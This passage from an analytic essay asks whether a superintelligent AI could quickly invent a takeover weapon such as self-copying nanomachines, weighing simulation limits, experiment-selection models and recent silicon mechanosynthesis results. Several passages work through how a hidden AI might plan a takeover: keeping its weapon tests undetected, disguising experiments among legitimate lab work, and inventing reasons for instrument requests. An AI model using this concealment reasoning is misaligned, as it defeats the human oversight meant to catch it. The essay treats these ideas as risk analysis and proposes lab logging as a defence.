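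Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is their example of the last way they give to reduce testing, which is to take the ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true. Kaiser describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the first satellite in the programme, launched in June 1977, had a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground, because some of the engineers did not trust the prediction. The physicist Neil Ashby, who developed much of the theory behind the GPS corrections, reports in *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* that the clock ran for about 20 days without the correction and gained 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5. The controllers then switched the correction on.

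So the engineers still did the test, but in orbit, after launching the satellite without the answer. They could do this because they had only one main uncertainty, they knew about it in advance, and a wrong guess would have done no harm. An AI could build adjustable machines too, but it would then need time to watch how they performed and correct them. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Ten switches could cover them all, but only if each switch controlled its own part of the machine without disrupting the other parts.

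Knowing the theory did not prevent mistakes. Kaiser found that some engineers counted the same effect twice, and that one batch of receiver chips had the right equation but also a bug that stopped it from running. Ashby reports that the clocks' early factory setting was slightly wrong because somebody had left out a term, and that the specifications changed eight years after managers heard of the error. In a long dispute, outside physicists also warned that the Earth's rotation would put the clocks out by nine microseconds, 3,000 times what the system could tolerate. Two expert panels eventually concluded that the effect was real but that the engineers could calculate it and correct for it.

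A superintelligence should make fewer mistakes like these, since most of them were failures of reasoning or care. Rubidium clocks are harder to handle by reasoning alone because their frequency can jump unpredictably during launch. Controllers wait until each clock is in orbit, measure its frequency and send out a correction. Understanding relativity better would not help them, since they need to know what the launch did to that particular clock.

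### What experience supplies

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues more generally in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* against the belief that some skills can come only from practice. If that belief were true, an AI could not invent a new technology and use it successfully at the first attempt.

Ruthenis treats a practical rule of thumb as a claim that in environment *E*, action *A* is likely to achieve goal *G*. To find *A*, you need to know how the environment works and what you are trying to achieve. Ruthenis argues that you don't also need a set of examples, *T*, showing what happened when people tried various actions. Once you know the structure of *E*, you can work out *A* from *E* and *G*, so the examples add no information.

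A person who had forgotten noughts and crosses and heard the rules again would see immediately that the centre is a good first move, without playing any random games. Ruthenis thinks people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way to find out how an environment works, and because human intuition is much faster than careful reasoning. For example, nobody can plan each muscle movement during a fight. A superintelligence would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, so it could rely less on practice.

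The argument works if *E* is already known, but critics replied that experience is how one finds out about *E*. Ruthenis partly concedes this in a reply about rockets, saying that engineers could learn enough to build one correctly the first time from small experiments, including some that did not involve rockets at all. They don't do this because it would cost too much. The AI would then still need contact with the physical world, but it could avoid rehearsing the whole task. The Hiroshima bomb, whose parts scientists had tested separately, is a partial precedent.

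One commenter uses pinball to illustrate the limits of reasoning without experiments. Even an unlimited intelligence could not play an unfamiliar table at expert level from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show every worn bumper or uneven patch. The commenter adds that a few games or a scan with the right sensors could reveal these flaws, so it would not need the thousands of games a person would. Ruthenis agrees, because the sensors would supply the missing structure. But Ruthenis thinks nanotechnology is different, since almost any observation carries some information about the laws of physics, while hardly anything online describes one particular pinball table.

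Someone can also know *E* and still be unable to work out *A*. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody has calculated them all. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human by playing millions of games against itself. It could practice this way because a computer can follow the rules of chess exactly and very fast. Physicists can also write down the laws that govern ordinary matter briefly, but following them exactly is much harder.

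### Equations that cost too much to solve

One computational physicist uses the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, as an example of the problem. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, should in principle give the size of the gap. But every electron interacts with every other electron, so physicists cannot solve the equation for each one separately.

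Suppose a computer represents space as a grid with *K* points along each of three dimensions. Just to describe *N* electrons together, it has to store about *K*³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points in each direction, the computer would have to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

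Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular approach, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of tracking all of them jointly. Its simplest version is the local density approximation (LDA), whose cost grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, known as GW, has a cost that grows with the fourth power. The physicist gives rough running times on a 128-core supercomputer, on the simplifying assumption that the methods differ only in how they scale:

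| Electrons | LDA (cost grows as *N*³) | GW (cost grows as *N*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The number of electrons these methods can handle grows much more slowly than computer speed. With a machine a thousand times as fast, LDA could handle ten times as many electrons in the same time, and GW fewer than six times as many.

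The results also contain errors. LDA often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the full version of GW was out by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Neither method can guarantee an error below 1% for a material that nobody has measured, so physicists check their simulations against known materials before trusting them on new ones. They might use a quick calculation to reject most candidates and a slower one to narrow down the rest. This avoids many experiments, but someone still has to make the best few materials and measure them.

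A superintelligence might find better approximations. The physicist is right that mathematics limits how much accuracy anyone can get in a given time, but nobody knows where that limit is, so we can't use it to judge how far an AI could improve on today's methods. Quantum computers might also do some of these calculations much faster.

*Contra EY* includes a more abstract version of the objection, that simulating inventions perfectly would require solving problems with no known efficient solution. But an inventor doesn't have to solve every such problem and can avoid the hardest ones. Engineers can design a pipe that delivers water reliably even though they can't predict every swirl inside it. Finding such reliable designs can take a lot of experimenting, though, as it did with the transistor.

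### Shortcuts from protein data

Protein structure prediction is the best example of a computer avoiding a calculation that looks impossible. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to check. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It did this without trying all the shapes or solving Schrödinger's equation. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people used to ask how a superintelligence could possibly solve protein folding, and that he heard the question less often after that.

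AlphaFold 2 had learned shortcuts that work for proteins like those found in nature. It learned them from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined in the laboratory over several decades, along with the sequences of many related proteins. Ruthenis rightly sees this as evidence that existing data can hold answers that people have failed to extract. But the data came from many experiments, and a weapon unlike anything that exists would have no comparable archive, although some of its parts might.

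In 2022, Sokolsky pointed out limits to the AlphaFold example. AlphaFold gave only one stable shape for each protein and could not handle groups of proteins or the metals and other small molecules that attach to them. He expected an AI to spend decades managing laboratory experiments to fill such gaps. By 2024, AlphaFold 3 could predict many of those combinations, so his timescale now looks too long. His argument that predicting a structure is a long way from designing a working factory out of proteins is more convincing.

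A commenter on *Contra EY* proposed a way around the remaining gaps. An AI could avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict and build its machine from many simple pieces that it understands well. This would complicate the design but make each part more reliable. I think this is the strongest reply to the argument that the calculations take too much computing power, because the AI would not need the calculations that are impossible. The weakness is that the AI could understand each piece alone without knowing how hundreds of them behave together.

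### General laws and particular facts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that intelligence has diminishing returns. In an interview that a commenter quotes below *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he says of some problems in biology that "at some level, you just have to try things." Part of his reasoning is about obeying the law and getting medicines past regulators, which would not hold back an AI trying to seize power. The rest is about how much of biology anyone can work out without experiments.

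Another commenter there asks why anyone would, in principle, need an experiment when the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. In this view, experiments can reveal the laws, and after that they mostly save computing time. Others reply that the laws describe how things change but not what is there to begin with, so someone with all the laws and an enormous computer would still have to find out what a dog is before saying anything useful about dogs.

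The same is true of materials. Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation would not give the band gap of a particular block of silicon, which depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure. The physicist who gives this example also imagines an AI trying to guess a password that is the name of somebody's first cat. If a stranger named the cat decades ago and nobody wrote the name down, the AI has almost nothing to reason from.

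In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this to AI training. He argues that for most tasks people have left descriptions and advice but no record of the steps involved, so getting better at learning from small amounts of data won't help when there is none. Programming is an exception, because the code people have written is the work itself. He adds that some data cannot exist yet, such as how customers will respond to a product nobody has offered them. The claim that there is no relevant data is too strong for physical inventions, since a new machine still obeys familiar laws and may use familiar materials. It is more plausible where the outcome depends on how people will react to something they have never seen.

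The main disagreement is therefore about how much a new machine has in common with things people have already measured. Ruthenis thinks existing data may already narrow the design of nanotechnology to one answer or nearly one, as they did for protein structures. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues instead that most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to nanomachines and would not come from unrelated experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares do not go as far as Ruthenis. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also on their book's website, they say that AIs would have to spend some time on physical tests but that the delay probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. They can accept most of the third premise as long as the tests are few, quick and easy to hide.

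## How far intelligence speeds up research that needs tests

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that tests for a new weapon would take a long time or people would notice them. The claim about time rests on the experimental bottleneck, which means that the time and cost of physical tests limit the speed of research, however fast the thinking. The simplest way to quantify this limit comes from computing.

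In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that making one part of a job faster helps only in proportion to the time that part takes up. Suppose a fraction *p* of the time goes on a part that becomes *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The If Anyone Builds It website illustrates the idea with a three-hour shopping trip, including two hours on horseback to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. With *p* at 2/3 and *s* at 10, the trip gets only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

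A faster thinker can shorten the thinking in a research project, but not the testing. If thinking takes up 90% of the project, a faster thinker can finish it at most ten times as fast. To fit Sokolsky's 30 years of development into the week of Yudkowsky's 2008 story, an AI would have to finish all its testing in that week, which is about 0.06% of the 30 years.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, though. A better thinker might also need fewer tests, and that calls for a different model.

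### Choosing what to test

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a share *r* of them are productive, meaning that a test would lead to progress. With probability *b*, which stands for the agent's intelligence, it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

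*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

Every test takes the same time, whoever chose it. The speedup of one agent over another is then just the ratio of their chances. Luuk gives a "superintelligent" agent a *b* of 0.9 and a "regular" one a *b* of 0.1, which leads to these results:

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Tests per success, superintelligent | Tests per success, regular | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
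| 1 in 2 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| approaching none | 1.11 | 10 | 9 |

The superintelligent agent needs about one test per success in every row. Its lead grows because the regular agent wastes more tests as good hypotheses get rarer. When random picks almost never succeed, the speedup approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9. Luuk concludes that the speedup can never exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, however hard the problem is.

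Luuk then simulated research in which discoveries depend on each other. Each run had 100 real hypotheses, and most scenarios added several hundred useless ones. A real hypothesis could help or hurt depending on what the agent had already adopted, and some became testable only after the agent had confirmed others. Luuk measured the time until the agent had made every gain it could find. He ran six scenarios 100 times each, with five levels of intelligence. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. Two scenarios also had ten gates, which represent delays such as waiting for someone's approval. The gates made certain tests 20 times slower in the digital case and five times slower in the physical one.

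| Scenario | Regular | Superintelligent | Perfect chooser | Speedup, superintelligent over regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
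| Physical with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

All the speedups are below the ceiling of 9. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units in the physical domain, against 9.4 in the digital one, mostly because Luuk set physical tests to be 100 times slower. The agent ran only about nine tests in each domain. If each test took a month, it would need nine months. To finish in a week, it would have to complete each test in under 19 hours. The number of tests depends on the simulated landscape, so a real weapon could need more or fewer.

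Luuk also finds that gates hold back a superintelligent agent disproportionately. In the digital domain, they made it 4.9 times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. The effect is disproportionate only as a ratio, since the gates added about 56 units to the regular agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's. The superintelligent agent remained faster, but by a smaller ratio.

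### The fast-takeoff dilemma

The first two scenarios differ only in their number of useless hypotheses, and the second has three for every real one. The superintelligent agent went from 12 units in the first scenario to 13 in the second, while the regular agent went from 22 to 98. The speedup rose from 1.8 to 7.5 almost entirely because the regular agent got slower.

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through new physical technology. If the remaining problems are easy, people could solve them nearly as fast, so superintelligence adds little. If they are hard, superintelligence has a large advantage over humans, but it has to settle the physical questions with experiments that take time, so progress could still be slow.

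The claim that hard physical problems need slow tests comes from Luuk's view of how science works. The simulation isn't evidence for it, because he set the length of a test himself. The dilemma also matters less to an AI that can wait. A speedup of 8.9 times, the largest in the table, would shrink Sokolsky's 30 years to about three years and four months, which is far too slow for Yudkowsky's story but not for Bostrom's.

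Luuk places the testing problem within a chain of six conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it gets it fast.
4. It turns the knowledge into control of something decisive, also fast.
5. Knowledge and control together make it capable of causing a catastrophe.
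6. It uses that capability for catastrophic ends without delay.

Slow tests can break this chain only at the third condition. Luuk accepts that two routes avoid slow tests. In one, a system that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and the agent only has to get past the people and safeguards that control access to it. In the other, the decisive step is purely digital, so the agent can test its ideas at the speed of a computer. Neither route needs a new physical weapon, so Luuk's argument is against only one kind of fast takeover. He says his chain doesn't cover slower catastrophes or accidental ones.

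Mathematics shows how fast research can go when a computer can check the results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. On average, a result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by one of the company's commercial systems. But as Luuk points out, a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it.

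Digital research can have bottlenecks too. AI developers test new ideas by training models, which uses scarce computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, finds mixed evidence on whether this limit would stop software from improving itself explosively. It reports that the limited data point against an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers writing code faster and running more experiments, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind both measures. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reader's comment on OpenAI's charts, reports that by November the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing, while lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold.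 Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the pattern is what one would expect from Amdahl's law if writing code were no longer the slow part.

### How high is the ceiling?

Luuk's ceiling of 9 follows from the value of *b* he chose for the regular agent, and nobody has measured *b* for human scientists. If it were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100, and in Luuk's simulation the superintelligent agent was up to 55 times faster than an agent with that value. If people chose entirely at random, *b* would be zero and there would be no ceiling. The formula therefore gives no independent reason to think superintelligence would speed up research ninefold rather than a hundredfold. Still, a 55-fold speedup would turn 30 years into six and a half months, which is far longer than Yudkowsky's week.

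Researchers have measured something similar in self-driving labs, where an algorithm chooses each experiment based on earlier results and machines carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected studies that counted how many experiments such algorithms saved. In the median study, the comparison method needed six times as many experiments as the algorithm, and this ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100 across studies. The savings tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

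Most of these comparisons were with random choice, and people usually do better than that. When human experts searched for the best temperature for making a material, they needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. In a harder test on a chemical reaction with ten variables, 50 expert chemists did better than the algorithm for the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. These results show that better choices can save many experiments, though the algorithms still needed dozens. They don't show the limit of what a superintelligence could do, because these algorithms are far simpler and know almost no chemistry.

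Luuk's definition of knowledge also favours his conclusion. He counts a hypothesis as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But an AI can act on an unconfirmed belief, as the scientists behind the Hiroshima bomb did when they released it for use without a full test. An AI confident enough in its calculations could skip some of the tests in Luuk's model, at the risk of a failure it could not undo.

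### Faster tests and more of them

Luuk says the strongest structural assumption in his model is that each test takes a fixed amount of time. He argues that any new method of testing would itself need testing, but concedes that better instruments could make later experiments much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. Suppose an AI needs to run 100 tests one after another, and each takes ten days. The tests would take 1,000 days. If the AI first spent 100 days developing an instrument that cut each test to one day, it would finish in 200 days. This fivefold speedup comes from faster tests, so Luuk's ceiling on the gain from choosing better hypotheses doesn't limit it.

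The AI could also run tests side by side. If the same 100 tests fell into five rounds of 20, with each round depending on the one before, an AI with 20 sets of equipment would finish in 50 days. More equipment would not shorten this, because the AI would still need each round's results before planning the next. Luuk also points out that parallel tests produce more results without shortening the wait for any one of them.

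Parallel testing helps less intelligent researchers too. In Luuk's model, when one hypothesis in 100 is productive, the superintelligent agent has a 90% chance of success with a single test. The regular agent has an 11% chance, but running 20 independent tests at once would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. People would have far more laboratories than an AI in hiding, so they could partly make up for being worse at choosing experiments, as long as they were working on the same problem.

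The simulation also simplifies testing by having each test give a yes or a no about one hypothesis, while real experiments often reveal more. Luuk replies that richer results would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, which he thinks his ceiling already includes. The ceiling does not seem to include it, because it compares two agents using the same kind of test. If one experiment could settle three hypotheses, the perfect chooser might need three tests instead of nine, provided none of the hypotheses had to wait for an earlier result.

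MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, least. They also use a model from growth economics to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for limited equipment. It treats research effort as a mixture of thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 0.3, and assumes that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. In this model, making progress ten times faster would take about 21 times as much thinking if physical inputs were no constraint, and about 80 times as much if they stayed fixed.

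This model has no ceiling, because more thinking always makes up for some of the missing equipment. With physical inputs fixed, ten million times as much thinking would at first make progress nearly 5,000 times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes a more restrictive model, in which AIs use up the tasks they can do in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. There, the same increase in research effort makes progress only about 13 times faster. Neither figure accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. The two models fit today's research about equally well, but they give very different results at ten million times the effort, where nobody has data.

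MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade or less. That pace would turn Sokolsky's 30 years into three, but their forecast is for a whole economy, in which people move into running experiments under the direction of AIs, companies invest in more equipment, and robots later take over the physical work. An AI planning a takeover in secret couldn't reorganise the economy around its weapon without people asking why.

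### The price of secrecy

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a hypothetical search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 candidates and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument needed to measure them has time for only two. Before the measurement, someone may have to prepare a specimen and get through a safety review, and the result is useful only if the instrument's condition was well recorded. More intelligence could improve the list of 40, but it would not create more time on the instrument.

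Many ways to test faster require this kind of access. An AI could apply for it openly under a false description, but reviewers would then see its experiments. Or it could acquire its own equipment, but it would then need suppliers, buildings and probably people to do the work. Luuk adds that large-scale parallel testing takes extensive resources and permissions, so an AI able to do it would already have considerable control over the physical world.

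Running tests in parallel gives people less time to discover the plan, but acquiring the extra equipment could expose it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the programme's 100 tests has a 1% chance of leading someone to discover the plan. The AI would get through all 100 undiscovered about 37% of the time, whether it ran them in sequence or in parallel. If there is also a 1% chance each month that people find out for some other reason, such as a routine security check, the AI's chance of staying hidden falls to about 26% over the 1,000 days needed to run the tests in sequence. It is about 36% over the 50 days needed to run them in parallel. But if acquiring 20 sets of equipment raised the risk per test from 1% to just 1.3%, the advantage of running them in parallel would disappear.

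The AI does best by needing fewer tests, which saves time and lowers its risk of being detected. In Luuk's model, if one hypothesis in 100 is productive, the superintelligent agent would need about ten tests to get nine successes, and the regular agent about 83. If each test carried a 1% risk of detection, the superintelligent agent would stay hidden about 90% of the time and the regular agent about 44%. Skill at choosing experiments may therefore help a hidden AI more by keeping it hidden than by speeding up its research.

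These sums count every test as equally suspicious, but an AI would try to make its tests look ordinary. That would be easier if it already ran laboratories for people. DeBardeleben warns that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between human checks, and a few weapons experiments might pass unnoticed among thousands of legitimate ones. He recommends that laboratories record agents' actions from the first one and require a reason for each request to use an instrument. An AI could invent reasons, but it would have to keep them consistent with the measurements it asked for, which would be harder for a more unusual weapon.

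## Molecular nanotechnology as the test case

Molecular nanotechnology, the invention in Yudkowsky's scenario, is a useful test of these arguments because people have spent more than twenty years trying to make it work. They have produced detailed simulations, a failed attempt on diamond and, since late 2025, a series of successful experiments on silicon.

### Drexler's factories

The idea comes mainly from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In his first paper on the subject, in 1981, he pointed out that some proteins do the same jobs as machine parts. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*, his examples included motors, cables, pumps and conveyor belts. In cells, the ribosome works like a production line, linking small molecules into proteins in the order that genes specify. If cells can build working machines this small, engineers might be able to design others. Drexler's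 book *Nanosystems* (1992) described some made of diamond and similarly stiff materials.

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until they react. Drexler proposed using a machine to hold a reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where it should bond, a method called mechanosynthesis. A "nanofactory" would do this on a large scale, taking in simple ingredients and following a data file, much as a 3D printer does. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a nanofactory would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and Drexler suggests such systems could make everything modern industry makes and more.

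A single microscopic assembler would produce almost nothing. But if it and each of its copies could make another copy every day, there would be more than a trillion after 40 days, as long as materials and energy didn't run out.

An AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to want such a machine. Its computers need electricity, repairs and new chips, and the chips come from factories with suppliers all over the world. If it killed the people who do this work, it would eventually shut itself down. Yudkowsky gives this as his reason for not using a pandemic as his main example, since an AI would first need its own means of manufacturing. A self-copying factory could provide that without human industry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, says the technology would probably make it easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly from a very small base. It also found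 little consensus on whether, how or when anyone could build the technology.

Drexler has distanced himself from "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume the planet. He calls these scenarios popular fantasies that grew out of statements in his first book, and says the ideas behind those statements were obsolete within a few years. Yudkowsky's machines, which copy themselves in the open environment, are closer to grey goo than to a factory that stays in one place.

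The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that even the factory was possible. He argued that a mechanical assembler would have "fat fingers", because it would need to control too many atoms at once in too little space, and "sticky fingers", because it could not reliably let go of what it was holding. Drexler replied that his machines would hold a whole reactive group by a chemical bond, rather than use a finger for each atom, and that the tool's shape and restricted movement would steer the reaction. Their exchange ended in 2003 without an experiment that could settle it.

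### Ten months with diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who built on Drexler's work, set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned first to place atoms one step at a time, then to assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory. They expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

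In 2023, the computational physicist who used the band gap to show the limits of simulation reviewed what the project had achieved. All the publications the physicist could find on its list were theoretical or computational.

One of them simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool at this scale can't simply grip and release an object, so it has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond. The physicist compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the atoms bonded easily to the diamond, but pulling the tool away tended to pull them off again. A tool containing germanium failed four times in five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later paper, researchers reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. The physicist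 found this surprising, because the atoms would end up in the less favourable position, but did not feel expert enough to say it was wrong.

Only one experimental team joined the project. The team's leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had debated a supporter of the technology in 2004 and called even the basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible". His group began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with a few poor images of the surface. Without good images, they could not have told whether they had placed an atom correctly.

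Much of the trouble came from the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The group had more success after changing to silicon, where they operated a tiny switch by mechanical force.

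The physicist concluded that, at the rate of research in 2023, nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they ever arrived. Moriarty agreed that they were a very long way off. He said nobody had yet used a microscope probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down was much harder than pushing one across a surface. Enthusiasts already had a poor record of prediction. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

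But the rate of research was hard to judge from outside. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post about a 2025 paper of the same name, Damian Allis recalls that the field's last academic paper came out in 2011 and that its researchers then filed patents instead. Allis had joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on the company's recent papers.

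This bears on whether people would notice an AI's experiments. CBN worked for years on one of the most discussed technologies in AI risk, yet a careful reviewer who consulted a leading experimentalist still thought the field was fairly dead. But CBN was hiding only its results. Its patents were public, and the Canadian government helped to fund it. An AI could likewise run a legitimate-looking company, but it would also have to conceal its product's purpose.

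### Carbon on silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope brings a sharp metal tip extremely close to a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. The tip can also move atoms, but it is an unreliable tool for chemistry because researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and touching the surface can rearrange those atoms.

CBN responded by inverting the microscope. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used a flat silicon crystal as the moving part and placed tall, rigid molecules on the surface opposite. Each upright molecule acts as a tip that images the crystal. It can also pull an atom off the crystal or leave some of its own atoms there. The team removed a single hydrogen atom of its choice in 27 of 28 trials.

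In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had added carbon to silicon at 4 K (about −269 °C). A layer of hydrogen on the silicon kept it from reacting. The team removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, found an upright molecule, and stripped off the iodine atom that protected the two carbon atoms at its top.

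They then switched off the voltage, moved the crystal towards the molecule, pulled it back and took an image. If nothing had changed, they tried again 50 picometres deeper, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. They repeated this until the image showed a reaction. Then they moved the crystal over a fresh molecule and used that molecule to inspect the result.

By repeating the procedure, they built two four-carbon chains side by side in four stages:

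| Stage | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the stages are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing all four is about 70%. The team also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. The isolated pairs stayed intact for days to weeks.

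*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on bare silicon, without the hydrogen layer. The same kind of molecule left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This unpredictability limited the team to sequences of about five steps when it was trying to build a particular structure.

The team then redesigned the molecule to favour pulling out silicon. They reasoned that a tighter hold on the carbon pair would help, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon. They also shortened the legs to reduce the number of ways the molecule could attach to the surface. The new version removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 attempts at 77 K. They used it to remove about ten atoms to make an L shape. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they found it in the image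 and removed it.

### From four atoms to a factory

The longest carbon chain in these experiments has four atoms. *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic overview on a cryonics website, lists many of the missing capabilities. The team has to use a new molecule for each step, because nobody has shown how to reload a spent one. The tools can move only a few kinds of atoms, and only one tool works at a time. Nobody has used them to build a moving part, let alone a machine with its own power and controls.

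Reliability is another obstacle. At 93% per step, a structure that took 100 steps would be built without a mistake about once in 1,400 attempts. A structure that took a million steps would be perfect only 37% of the time, even at 99.9999% per step. A factory would need to find and fix its own errors, or use designs that still work with some atoms out of place. The stray silicon atom shows that correction is possible in a simple case.

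Speed is another problem. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across, about the size of a bacterium, contains roughly 176 billion atoms. A tool that placed one carbon pair every second would take about 2,800 years to build it, and CBN's method is even slower because the team keeps stopping to take images. Running many tools at once would solve this, but somebody would first have to make them.

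The experiments also need an extremely good vacuum and temperatures far below anything found outdoors. *Mechanosynthesis* points out that a product does not have to work in the conditions where it is made. For example, manufacturers make computer chips in vacuum chambers, and people use them in ordinary rooms. This is a fair reply for a factory that stays in a laboratory, but it works less well for machines that copy themselves in the open air, because they would have to build the copies there. They would need a different chemistry or a tiny vacuum chamber of their own.

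### How much a better thinker could have skipped

CBN's results came three years after the estimate of at least 60 years, but they don't refute it, because it was for a working factory. They don't refute Moriarty's "practically near-impossible" either, since he was referring to a specific reaction on diamond, which nobody has yet carried out. But the results count heavily against Smalley's broader objection. The molecules hold a carbon pair, carry it to a chosen place and let go, so good design solved the "sticky fingers" problem in at least this case.

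Sceptics of one-shot invention can point to how the researchers solved it. Freitas and Merkle had been working on carbon placement since the early 2000s, and the May 2026 paper has 47 authors. They succeeded on a different surface from the one in the original plan, with a microscope that the plan did not include. They found how far to push the crystal by trial and error, checking the result after each attempt, rather than relying on a calculation.

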